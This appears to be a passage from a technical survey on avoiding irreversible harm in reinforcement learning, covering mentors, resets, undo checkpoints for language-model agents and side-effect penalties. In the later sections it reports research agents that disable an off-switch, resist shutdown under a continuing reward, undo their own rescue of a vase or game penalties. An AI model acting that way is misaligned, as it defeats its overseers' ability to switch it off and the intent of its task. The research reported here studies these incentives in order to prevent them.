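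- State-based regret, E[ Σₜ r(sₜᵐ, πᵐ(sₜᵐ)) − Σₜ r(sₜ, πᵐ(sₜ)) ], measures how much worse the agent's states are.
- Action-based regret, E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, πᵐ(sₜ)) − Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], measures how much worse its actions are in those states.

An agent that goes to Hell has a state-based regret of T − 1 and an action-based regret of zero. In general, the state-based regret is at most T times the bound on catastrophe regret, or 100,000L in the example. The action-based regret is at most the number of mistakes, about 10, because each mistake reduces immediate reward by at most one unit.

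### How strong the guarantee is

The final result, Theorem 10, combines the three reductions. The expected regret is at most of the order of

L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ),

and the expected number of questions is at most of the order of

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + E[wⁿ]).

The VC dimension d measures how varied the class of possible mentor policies is, and w is the width of the region the agent visits. The parameter σ, between 0 and 1, controls how spread out the next state's distribution must be, because no region may be more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under some fixed reference distribution.

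Both bounds are only just sublinear. For a million steps, the power of T is about 100,000 when n = 2 and about 530,000 when n = 10. The other factors weaken the bounds further. The term wⁿ alone is 1,024 for a region two units wide in ten dimensions. With d, L and σ all equal to 1 and no further constants, the bound on regret falls below T, the most the agent could lose, only after tens of millions of steps when n = 2 and about 10⁴⁴ steps when n = 10.

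Bounds this large also occur in environments where the learner can recover from every error. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko's 2012 bound for infinite MDPs of this kind has the same exponent. The exponent comes from the number of points needed to cover an n-dimensional space.

The condition on σ also means that deterministic moves can lead to at most 1/σ different states in total, so an infinite state space requires noisy movement. An alternative version of the theorem drops this condition but needs a much simpler class of policies, one that cannot include every rule of the form "brake if the wall is closer than x".

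Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Part of it takes a lot of computation, and the agent must observe the state completely and know the class of policies. The algorithm also needs exact distances between states, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody knows how to build one. They suggest that data collected in advance could greatly reduce the number of questions the agent asks.

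### Mentors in environments of any kind

Cohen and Hutter's work on mentors goes beyond MDPs to environments whose behaviour may depend on the whole history. Mentee, the agent in the paper by Cohen and colleagues, explores only by letting the mentor act. The more it expects to learn from this, the more likely it is to defer. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it can learn only a finite amount, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. Mentee's expected future reward eventually at least matches what the mentor could obtain from the same position.

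The comparison starts from Mentee's current position, so Mentee can satisfy it even in a trap. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe. When Mentee acts on its own judgement, it may still generalize badly from what it has seen and destroy itself.

Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

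*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) also protects the agent when it acts on its own. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability, keeps enough of the most probable ones to cover a share β of its belief, say 95%, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. It asks the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do clearly better than this cautious policy. With a high enough β, the agent will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event, even if its designers could not have defined that event. But the mentor may cause it first. If the mentor once slid into Crater in version B, the guarantee would no longer rule out the agent doing the same. The method is also computationally intractable.

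The table compares what these approaches require of the mentor.

| Work | What the mentor does | Requirements | What the learner achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Acts when asked | Never lowers the best long-run reward; sometimes acts optimally | Nearly optimal reward |
| Maillard and colleagues | Supplies runs of the learner's policy | Can run it without trapping the learner | Active regret of order √T |
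| Cohen and colleagues | Acts when asked | Does not cause the harm in question; policy in a countable class | At least the mentor's value from the current position |
| Cohen and Hutter | Acts when asked | Policy in a countable class | The same, and probably no unprecedented events |
| Plaut and colleagues | Shows its action | Fixed policy in a known class; local generalization | Total reward close to the mentor's |

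### Abstaining when there is no mentor

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that it may be impractical to give every deployed AI system a human supervisor, and that an agent may have to behave safely before help arrives. In their model, the agent sees an input x, a point in n-dimensional space, and either commits or abstains. Committing means following an existing policy that works well on familiar inputs. Its reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, and it changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0 and provides no information. The origin represents the most familiar input, where committing gives a positive reward.

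Two impossibility results show why caution is necessary and where it stops helping. In the first, the agent always commits on its first step, as standard algorithms do when they try every action once. If the reward for committing on input x is 1 − L‖x‖ and the average distance of inputs from the origin is infinite, the expected loss from that one step is infinite.

In the other result, all inputs lie at distance T from the origin. Committing might always give 1, or it might give 1 − LT.

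As in Heaven or Hell with the option to wait, the agent learns nothing before it acts, so it has the same probability p of ever committing in both cases. It loses LT − 1 if it commits once in the bad case, and T if it never commits in the good case. The expected losses are therefore at least p(LT − 1) and (1 − p)T, and the larger one grows in proportion to T, whatever p is.

Liaw and Plaut therefore let the agent learn only where mistakes are tolerable. It abstains on all inputs further than ln T from the origin. It divides the region inside this radius into small cubes and commits in each cube until the data show, with high confidence, that committing there is harmful. With L = 1 and a million steps, the agent loses at most about 14 from a single mistake, which is bad but not catastrophic.

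If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most of the order of

(L + s²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · Pr(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

where s describes the noise in the rewards. The last term is the cost of abstaining on unfamiliar inputs. Since ln T grows, these inputs become rarer and the total is sublinear. Again, the bound becomes useful very late. For n = 2 and a million steps, the first term is about 83 million before constants, while an agent that always abstained would lose at most a million. The first term falls below that level only at about 10²⁰ steps.

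The model also leaves out traps, the central difficulty of irreversible MDPs. The agent's choices do not affect later inputs, so it cannot enter a trap, and even an enormous loss becomes negligible over a long enough run. Liaw and Plaut leave trap states to future work. Abstaining may also be unsafe in an MDP. The rover can wait safely at Base in version A, but in version C it slips into Crater even while waiting, and doing nothing does not help the car that is too close to the wall to brake. To abstain reliably, an agent needs a safe invariant set and a policy for staying in it.

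### Does a mentor only move the problem?

One objection is that a mentor helps only because someone already knows what is safe. Plaut and colleagues concede that their work is not immune to the Heaven or Hell problem. They defend the mentor as a practical addition to assumptions such as reversibility and resets, citing a doctor who oversees AI surgeons and a backup driver in an autonomous car. Kosoy replies that nobody can avoid traps without prior knowledge, but that this knowledge already exists for any task people can do, and the challenge is to transfer it to the learner.

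The objection is right, but it applies equally to SafeMDP's safe starting set and to every other method that avoids traps. The methods differ in how much someone must know and in what form. A mentor needs to act well but doesn't have to write down rules, list the unsafe states or judge the agent's plans. Judging plans may be harder than acting well. Cohen and Hutter warn that a supervisor may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even one so complex that the supervisor would never carry it out.

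The objection is stronger where nobody can yet do the task safely. Plaut and colleagues' agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations, but on another planet these may be just as unfamiliar to the mentor. Their guarantee is also relative to the mentor's performance. If the mentor hurries on every trip in version A, the agent learns to do the same, and it can have almost no regret even if both end up in Crater.

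Cohen and colleagues suggest looking at parents, who try for years to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that a mistake may lead to a broken arm but not a broken neck. By the time the child leaves home, they should know which unknown things are too dangerous to try. This approach still relies on recoverability during learning, which supervision provides.

In all the models where a mentor shows or takes an action, the mentor responds before anything else happens. But a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 40 metres if its backup driver takes two seconds to respond. If the mentor can't respond immediately, the agent needs somewhere safe to wait, though it doesn't need to be able to return to where it was.

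## Can resets or undo actions supply the ability to return?

Unlike a mentor, who helps the agent avoid mistakes, a reset helps after the agent has made one. At the end of an episode, a person or a program puts the agent and its surroundings back in a starting state. Resetting a simulator takes almost no time or computation, so an agent can train there for millions of episodes in an environment full of traps.

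### A reset as an extra transition

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CRONOS*, write occasional resets into the transition probabilities. If a reset happens with probability ε at each step, and ρ is the distribution of starting states, the new probabilities are

p̂(s′ | s, a) = (1 − ε) p(s′ | s, a) + ε ρ(s′).

Every action in every state can now lead to the start, so an agent can no longer get stuck elsewhere. In version A with Base as the start and ε = 0.01, a rover in Crater gets back to Base after 100 steps on average. The MDP becomes communicating, and its diameter falls from infinity to about 101 steps, the average time from Crater to Ridge. In the long run, a rover that follows "go, hurry" spends about 71% of its time in Crater instead of all of it, and it can use what it learned there to choose better.

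A finite MDP with such resets is always unichain, because the start is accessible from every state under every policy. Huang (2020), in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proves a related result for tasks with episodes of limited length: under any policy, the learning process has a unique steady state. Resets do not make an MDP ergodic under every policy, because a rover that only waits at Base never visits Ridge. They also come too late to satisfy a hard constraint against entering Crater, since the rover has already been there.

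The formula assumes that a reset restores everything that matters. Suppose each fall into Crater breaks one of the rover's five instruments. The state must then include the number of working instruments, so a crew that lifts the rover back to Base without repairing it does not return it to the starting state. The rover is no longer trapped in Crater, but the damage is permanent.

Outside a simulator, someone usually has to carry out the reset. Wu and colleagues measured the effect of less frequent resets by fine-tuning two pretrained robot policies, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, in simulation on 16 tasks that involve putting an object on a receptacle. Each attempt lasts up to 80 steps and begins where the last one ended, unless there is a reset in between.

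| Steps between resets | OpenVLA: success | SpatialVLA: success |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 65% | 65% |
| 320 | 37% | 25% |
| 2,560 | 0% | 2% |

With few resets, the robot gradually scattered the objects until some were out of its reach, and it could learn nothing until the next reset. Returning the arm to its usual pose between tasks, which needs no human help, raised SpatialVLA's success rate by 25 percentage points at the middle reset interval and 10 at the longest. A larger gain came from a script that checked between tasks whether an object had left the table or the robot's reach and, if so, triggered a reset. At the longest interval, this raised success from 14% to 64%. The script also did best when every method had the same budget of 1,000 resets, so its advantage did not come merely from resetting more often.

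### Learning to reset

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the agent learn to perform its own resets. The agent trains a forward policy, which attempts the task, together with a reset policy, which earns rewards for bringing the environment back to a typical starting state. The agent learns this reset policy by trial and error, whereas it computes Moldovan and Abbeel's return policy from its belief.

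1. The forward policy proposes an action a in state s.
2. The agent estimates Q_reset(s, a), the value to the reset policy of starting with this action. If a successful reset earns 1 and nothing else earns anything, this is the probability that the reset will succeed.
3. If the estimate is below a threshold Q_min, the agent does not take the action, and the reset policy takes over.
4. If the reset policy fails in N episodes in a row, a person performs a "hard" reset.

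All the experiments were simulations. In a small grid with absorbing states, an agent with a threshold of 0.4 needed 78% fewer hard resets than one with a threshold of 0, and it solved the task just as quickly. In a task where a robot arm pushes a puck that can leave its workspace, the agent eventually earned the same reward as one that got a hard reset after every episode, with half as many hard resets. A running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets and ended with a much higher reward, since it wasted less time at the bottom of the cliff.

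On the puck task, raising N from one attempt to four reduced hard resets by a further factor of 2.5 but also lowered the reward by up to a quarter, because an agent that is stuck learns nothing from trying again. Each continuous-control result is the median over the runs that solved the task. In most experiments, all five runs did.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a hard reset. In version A, the rover would have to fall into Crater at least once and have someone lift it out. Even a perfect estimate of the reset probability would not limit repeated risks, because hurrying has a reset probability of 0.95, so with Q_min = 0.9 the agent may hurry on every trip. The method also treats all hard resets as equally bad, although Eysenbach and colleagues point out that breaking a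 wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

Researchers later looked for other ways to reduce human help. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) formalised learning without outside resets, including in environments with irreversible dynamics. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to recognise irreversible states, so the agent need not fail N times before it calls someone. Another approach is to choose tasks that undo each other. *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) reports that one team trained a robot hand this way for over 60 hours without human resets. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) lists further variants, including one in which a second robot does the resetting.

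Telrandhe and Sharma measured what such practice requires on a cheap robot arm they had built. One policy put a cube in a tray, and another took it out. Over 51 minutes of robot time, they compared two rules for when to call a person.

| When the robot asks for help | Successful attempts | Execution time spent on failures |
|---|---|---|
| Only if the cube is out of reach | 79% | 27% |
| Also after two failures in a row | 66% | 36% |

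The difference in lost time was not statistically significant, and five sessions are too few to rank the rules. In the logs, a "place" attempt right after a failed one succeeded 8 times out of 13, so the robot was usually not stuck, which may explain why asking for help earlier brought no benefit. Most of the extra human time under the second rule was spent on cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach, which neither policy can bring back.

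Wu and colleagues found the same limit in their simulations. They trained SpatialVLA to put objects back in valid positions as an additional task, but it did no better than with periodic resets alone. This task was as hard to learn as the original ones, and the robot could get stuck while practising it.

### Estimating which actions are reversible

An agent might also learn which actions are irreversible without practising how to return to earlier states. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) infer this from the order of events. If an agent often sees a whole vase before a broken one and never the other way round, breaking a vase is probably irreversible.

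"There Is No Turning Back" (Grinsztajn et al., 2021) trains a neural network, without rewards or human labels, to judge which of two observations from the same run came first. For two states s and s′, let ψ be the probability that s′ comes after s when both occur in a run. If ψ is close to 1, the agent has rarely or never found a way back from s′ to s. If ψ is about ½, the order is arbitrary and the move is probably reversible. The score of an action in s is the average of ψ over the states s′ it may lead to. One version of the agent receives a penalty for actions with high scores, and another rejects them.

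The test environments include balancing a pole on a cart, crossing a lawn that footsteps spoil, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out again. In the simpler tasks, Grinsztajn and colleagues obtained policies that never failed and had no side effects, even without access to the reward function.

The score has two weaknesses in the rover example. First, it depends on what the agent happens to do. A rover that starts on Ridge, walks to Base and then waits always sees Ridge before Base, so walking looks irreversible, although the rover could go back at the next step. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) raise the same objection in *Learning to Undo*. Second, averaging hides rare disasters. If a rover in version A follows "go, hurry", ψ is about ½ for Ridge and Base, which alternate, and 1 for Ridge and Crater. Hurrying then scores about 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1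 = 0.525, barely more than the 0.5 for walking.

### Adding an undo action

Sorstkins and colleagues combine a simpler estimate with an undo. For each action in each state, their agent keeps a running estimate of how often it returns to that state within K steps of taking the action, and it subtracts a penalty from the reward if the estimate is low. The program also puts the agent back in its previous state if the new estimate of an action's value is at least three times as bad as the old one.

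The experiments used two small simulated environments, with 100,000 episodes each. In CliffWalking, the agent crosses a grid beside a cliff and loses 100 points per fall. In Taxi, it loses 10 points for each illegal attempt to pick up or drop off a passenger.

| Average per episode | Ordinary learner | With estimate and rollback |
|---|---|---|
| CliffWalking: falls | 2.2 | 0.004 |
| CliffWalking: rollbacks | – | 3.4 |
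| CliffWalking: total reward | −400 | −180 |
| Taxi: illegal moves | 110 | 0.07 |
| Taxi: rollbacks | – | 112 |
| Taxi: total reward | −1,653 | −567 |

The reversibility estimate did not contribute to this improvement. Rollback alone gave slightly higher rewards (−175 and −552), and the estimate alone gave worse rewards than the ordinary learner got.

Rollback also achieved less than the table suggests. In Taxi, the number of rollbacks is almost the same as the ordinary learner's number of illegal moves, so the agent seems to have made as many mistakes as before and had them cancelled. The reported rewards match the numbers of steps, illegal moves and deliveries only if a cancelled move loses no points. If each cancelled move in Taxi had lost the usual 10 points, the total reward would have been about −1,680, slightly worse than without rollback.

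CliffWalking and Taxi also contain no traps. In CliffWalking, the agent returns to the start after a fall, and in Taxi, an illegal move leaves the state unchanged. The experiments therefore do not test whether the method protects an agent's ability to return. Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a way to restore the previous state, which may be hard to provide in a real system. The rover in version A would need a transition from Crater back to Ridge, which it lacks.

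### Checkpoints for software agents

A software agent that works on files can have a real undo, because a program can save the files before each step. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for agents based on large language models. At each decision, the system saves a checkpoint of the working directory and the agent's context (the instructions, actions and results that the model reads). When the agent decides that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and context and adds the note.

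The test used 82 long engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After each failed submission, every agent learned which requirement it had failed first. The table gives the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Continue, with a monitor that blocks unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
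| Restart from the beginning, with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Return to a chosen checkpoint, with notes | 87.8% | 51.2% |

A restart is an ordinary reset, and it discards good work along with the mistake. In one task, an agent restarted 26 times without meeting all the requirements at once, while an agent that returned to a checkpoint kept its finished repairs and succeeded. The gain was smaller on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the scores were 83.1% with checkpoints, 78.7% without them and 70.8% with restarts.

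All three parts of the system mattered. With GPT-5.4, success fell to 51.2% without the notes and to 65.9% when the system restored only the files. When it restored only the context, success fell to 43.9%, well below the result without any rollback, presumably because the restored context no longer matched the files.

Every task can be solved without undoing anything, but an agent can still make a task impossible. In one task, it has to remove leaked passwords from a repository's history and recover colleagues' work from deleted branches. If it cleans the history first, it permanently destroys that work. The agent is then in a trap unless it can restore a checkpoint from before the cleanup.

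Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, add a language-model reviewer to a language-model agent. The reviewer checks for problems at intervals, even if the agent hasn't detected any. The system returns to the latest checkpoint that seems to precede the cause of the failure. On three benchmarks, this raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over other methods.

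### Effects that leave the system

AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to external services. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. There must be a full record of that state, the agent must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

They classified 536 tools that agents can use to read or change files, databases and online services. Of the 203 tools not classed as read-only, they put 115 in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance and kept only 75, moving most of the others to a less reversible class.

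Even local changes can be hard to undo if other people use the same system. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved file erased what someone else had written in the meantime. Merging the versions preserved both people's work if they had edited different paragraphs, but not if their edits overlapped. Deleting a database table the agent had created made the database look just as it had before the agent acted, but it also deleted a row another user had added later.

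*Atomix* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books a trip. The table combines it with cases from Waghmare and Sufi.

| Action | Way to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a private file | Restore a saved copy | Nothing, if nobody has changed it since |
| Hold a flight seat | Cancel for a refund | Little or nothing |
| Reserve a hotel room | Cancel | A fee |
| Post a public message | Delete it | Readers know what it said |
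| Send a confirmation email | None | The recipient has it |

If the state of the MDP includes what other people know, sending an email is an irreversible transition, and restoring the agent's files does not return the MDP to its earlier state. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls rollback "the rarest capability" of agents with persistent memory, and finds that undoing external effects is rarer still.

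Designers can instead delay actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. The system in *Cordon* (2026) lets an agent change local data reversibly but holds back external effects until it has checked the whole task. If the flight booking fails, the system can discard the unsent email. The delay lets the agent find many of its mistakes while it can still correct them, but it doesn't make a sent email reversible. It also works only if the agent doesn't need the recipient's reply to continue.

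An agent may also not know whether an action has taken effect. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated cases in which a server carries out a request but its confirmation gets lost. It tested two small language models on 12 tasks, such as renewing a subscription. The agents completed 83.5% of trials without the fault. When those successful trials were repeated with the fault, the agents completed only 46.7% of them. Agents that simply tried again caused duplicate effects, such as a second charge, in 53% of all trials.

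Commercial models also did worse when confirmations got lost. The most effective remedy was to label each request so the server could recognise a repeat. In the three tasks where the server supported such labels, agents that used them recovered every time without duplicates. In five tasks where nothing on the server prevented duplicates, every trial ended with a duplicate, even when the agent attached a label.

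## When is the ability to return a poor measure of safety?

A safety rule based on the ability to return can allow an agent to cause harm before it returns or to take too long to return. It can also forbid irreversible actions that are harmless or even desirable. The rule also depends on what the designers include in the state. Later measures of side effects (changes to the environment that the task does not require) address some of these problems by considering whether the agent can reach every state, not only its home state.

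### Harm before a slow return

Suppose an agent that manages a block of flats turns off the heating on a winter night and turns it on again in the morning. If the pipes freeze and burst, the action is irreversible under any state description that includes the pipes. But if the residents only have a miserable night, everything may be as it was, and comparing the states before and after won't reveal the harm. Designers then need a separate penalty or constraint, just as SafeMDP requires safe states as well as a way back. Waghmare and Sufi point out that a software agent's action may cause serious harm before anyone can compensate for it, so they don't treat reversibility as a substitute for limits on severity.

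A return may also be certain but far too slow. If each climb in version B succeeded one time in a million, the rover would still get home with probability one. The best reply is to discount the future, so that a long journey home counts as a loss. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, prove a bound on this loss. Suppose an agent can travel between two states with certainty, in k steps in the slower direction. For any rewards between 0 and 1, the best discounted totals attainable from the two states then differ by at most

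(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ).

As in the proof for UCRL2, the agent can always go to the better state first. With γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100. A return that takes ten steps limits the loss to 9.6, but one that takes 500 steps limits it only to 99.3, which is close to the maximum.

The same argument works for random travel times if we replace γᵏ with its average. For the climb out of Crater in version B with γ = 0.9, that average is 0.474, so the loss is at most 5.26 out of a possible 10. The loss equals this limit under the rover's own reward, since the best total is 10 from Base and 4.74 from Crater.

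### Irreversible actions that a task requires

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A constraint that the starting state must stay reachable would rule out the omelette, however much anyone wanted it. A penalty is more flexible, because a large enough reward for the task can outweigh it. But if the penalty depends only on whether the agent can return to one state, the first broken egg already incurs the maximum. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) compares breaking eggs with setting the kitchen on fire, which would add nothing to the penalty once an egg was broken.

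The 2020 paper proposes rewarding the agent for its ability to carry out possible future tasks, each of which is to reach a randomly chosen state. Returning to the start is just one of these tasks. The experiments used four small grid worlds. In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path. In Box, the agent must push a box out of its way, either to the side or, more quickly, into a corner from which it can't be recovered. Either push makes the exact starting position unreachable, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. In the other two worlds, the agent collects coins that disappear for good, and boxes again stand in the way. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode.

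| Extra reward | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to do future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | ran out of memory |
| Ability to do future tasks, neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

When the task itself was irreversible, rewarding the agent for being able to return had no effect. The agent lost that reward whatever it did, so it had no reason to spare the boxes.

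### What counts as the same state

If the state includes the time or the full history, no state ever recurs, so even an agent that does nothing can't return to where it started. Every action then incurs the same maximum penalty, so the penalty doesn't influence behaviour.

A designer can leave the clock out of the state description or accept a return to a similar state, but a coarser description may also hide damage, such as the rover's broken instruments. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses a different problem with very detailed descriptions. Many environments are so sensitive that any movement eventually changes details such as the weather. If all such changes count, the agent either does nothing or has a penalty so weak that it may not prevent real damage. Designers therefore have to decide which differences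 matter before they can measure reversibility.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 measure, relative reachability, takes all states into account. Let N be the number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y. The discounted reachability of y from x is

R(x; y) = max over policies π of E[γᴺ],

where γᴺ counts as 0 if the agent never arrives. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y, and it falls as the journey becomes longer or less certain. The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state b, which represents how things would otherwise be:

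d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Here |S| is the number of states, so the penalty d is the average loss of reachability across states, and gains do not offset losses. At each step the agent receives its ordinary reward minus β · d, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

For the rover, let γ be 0.9 and let Base be the baseline.

| State to reach | From Base | From Crater, version A | From Crater, version B |
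|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 0.474 |
| Ridge | 0.9 | 0 | 0.426 |
| Crater | 0.176 | 1 | 1 |

In version A, the rover in Crater has lost 1 for Base and 0.9 for Ridge, so the penalty is 1.9/3, or about 0.63. In version B, the losses are 0.526 and 0.474, and the penalty is about 0.33. Without discounting, the penalty would be 0.67 in version A and 0 in version B, where the rover can eventually reach every state. Discounting therefore penalizes a slow return, although a rover on Ridge also gets a small penalty of 0.03 for being one step from Base.

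Relative reachability solves the Box problem, because a box in a corner makes many more states unreachable than a box pushed aside. But it hardly distinguishes large amounts of damage from even larger ones. Suppose the state records which vases are intact, and the agent can break vases but not mend them. Each broken vase halves the number of states the agent can still reach, so without discounting, the penalty for breaking k vases is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. This is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two, 0.999 for ten and only slightly more for a hundred.

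The penalty also depends on how finely the designers divide the environment. If they split Crater in version A into eight positions that the rover can easily drive between, there are ten states instead of three. The penalty for falling in then drops from 0.63 to 0.19, although the danger is the same. Since all states have equal weight, an agent would also be penalised for permanently sealing off Crater. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, which the agent could learn from human feedback. The measure would then depend on human judgements about which states are valuable.

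### Choosing the baseline

If the baseline is the starting state, as for the rover, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that it should not interfere with. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who eats it. Once the sushi is eaten, states where it is intact are unreachable, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the sushi off the belt before it reaches the customer.

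The inaction baseline is the state the environment would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. Under this baseline, the agent has no reason to stop the customer from eating the sushi, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But the baseline can lead the agent to undo its own work, which is called offsetting. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so saving it makes the environment differ from the baseline. After collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to remove that difference.

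The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action only with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalised once for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. The table shows which combinations led to the desired behaviour in the 2018 experiments with discounting.

| Penalty | Baseline | Leaves the sushi | Keeps the vase safe | Keeps the box out of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
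| Baseline state harder to reach | Start | Yes | Yes | No |
| Baseline state harder to reach | Inaction | Yes | No | No |
| Baseline state harder to reach | Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Start | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first combination passes the sushi test only because the agent can't restore the starting state whatever it does.

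The stepwise baseline can miss delayed damage. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break even if the agent does nothing more, so by the time it lands, the baseline already includes a broken vase. The usual remedy is to simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing after each action, and to penalize it immediately for the predicted damage. The 2020 paper shows that this can leave the agent with no reason to prevent the damage. Suppose an agent on its way to the shops opens the front door, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. Closing the door doesn't cancel that penalty, so the agent leaves it open.

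Krakovna and colleagues therefore went back to recommending a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start, which gives the actual agent a reason to close the door. To prevent harmful offsetting, they proposed that the agent should keep earning its reward while the task remains complete. Lindner and colleagues object that this continuing reward gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that we need a new baseline that encourages the agent to close the door but not to put the vase back.

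Doing nothing may also be a poor standard of comparison. If an agent driving on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash, so a stepwise penalty would not discourage it from spilling coffee on the seats.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the ability to achieve goals instead of the ability to reach states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, R_n, each representing a goal the agent might have had. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest discounted total of Rᵢ the agent can get after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty for an action is

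Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent then receives its ordinary reward minus λ times this penalty, with the penalty divided by a scaling factor such as Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅). If each goal is to keep one particular vase intact, breaking ten vases incurs ten times the penalty of breaking one, unlike under relative reachability.

The formula counts gains in ability as well as losses. Suppose an agent's operators are about to switch it off. The agent could keep abilities it would otherwise lose by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. The drawback is that the formula also penalizes improvements.

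Turner and colleagues tested the method in five grid worlds with randomly generated goals. A version that planned ahead with a perfect model of the environment behaved well in all five. An agent using relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed in two, disabling its off-switch in one and putting a rescued vase back on its belt in the other. But the researchers attribute the difference to their method's stepwise baseline and its counting of gains, and expect relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same choices. The results are therefore not evidence that measuring goals works better than measuring states.

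More surprisingly, random goals were enough. In the grid world where a crate could get stuck in a corner, five were enough, even though none was chosen to protect the crate. This is probably because damage tends to interfere with many goals at once.

The 2020 study scaled the method up to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earns rewards for creating or removing certain cells. Changes to green cells don't affect its reward and count as side effects. The method used a single auxiliary goal, derived from a neural network that compressed each observation into one number.

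| Task | Side effects, relative to ordinary learning | Reward, relative to ordinary learning |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

The method reduced side effects in every task, but not reliably enough to protect anything that must not break. Using four or eight goals instead of one worked poorly, and the researchers could not explain why. The penalty shapes only the policy the agent eventually learns, so the agent can still make harmful mistakes during training.

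### Where these measures stand

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization (2022)* gives these methods a clearer justification. If an agent will learn its true objective only after a delay, it should meanwhile preserve its ability to pursue a wide range of plausible objectives. This argument does not require every change to be reversible.

The strength of the penalty, λ, is still hard to choose. In the 2019 experiments, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could do nothing else afterwards, and the scaled penalty for success was exactly 1 before it was multiplied by λ. The task reward was also 1, so the agent received 1 − λ for finishing, and it never finished when λ was above 1. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range of λ may be so narrow that a designer who lowers λ step by step goes straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe.

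Adjusting a penalty's strength can't fix it if it measures the wrong thing. In Lindner and colleagues' example, an agent runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty based on the mass of waste it releases. The agent may choose a process that releases a small amount of toxic waste over one that releases a larger amount of harmless waste.

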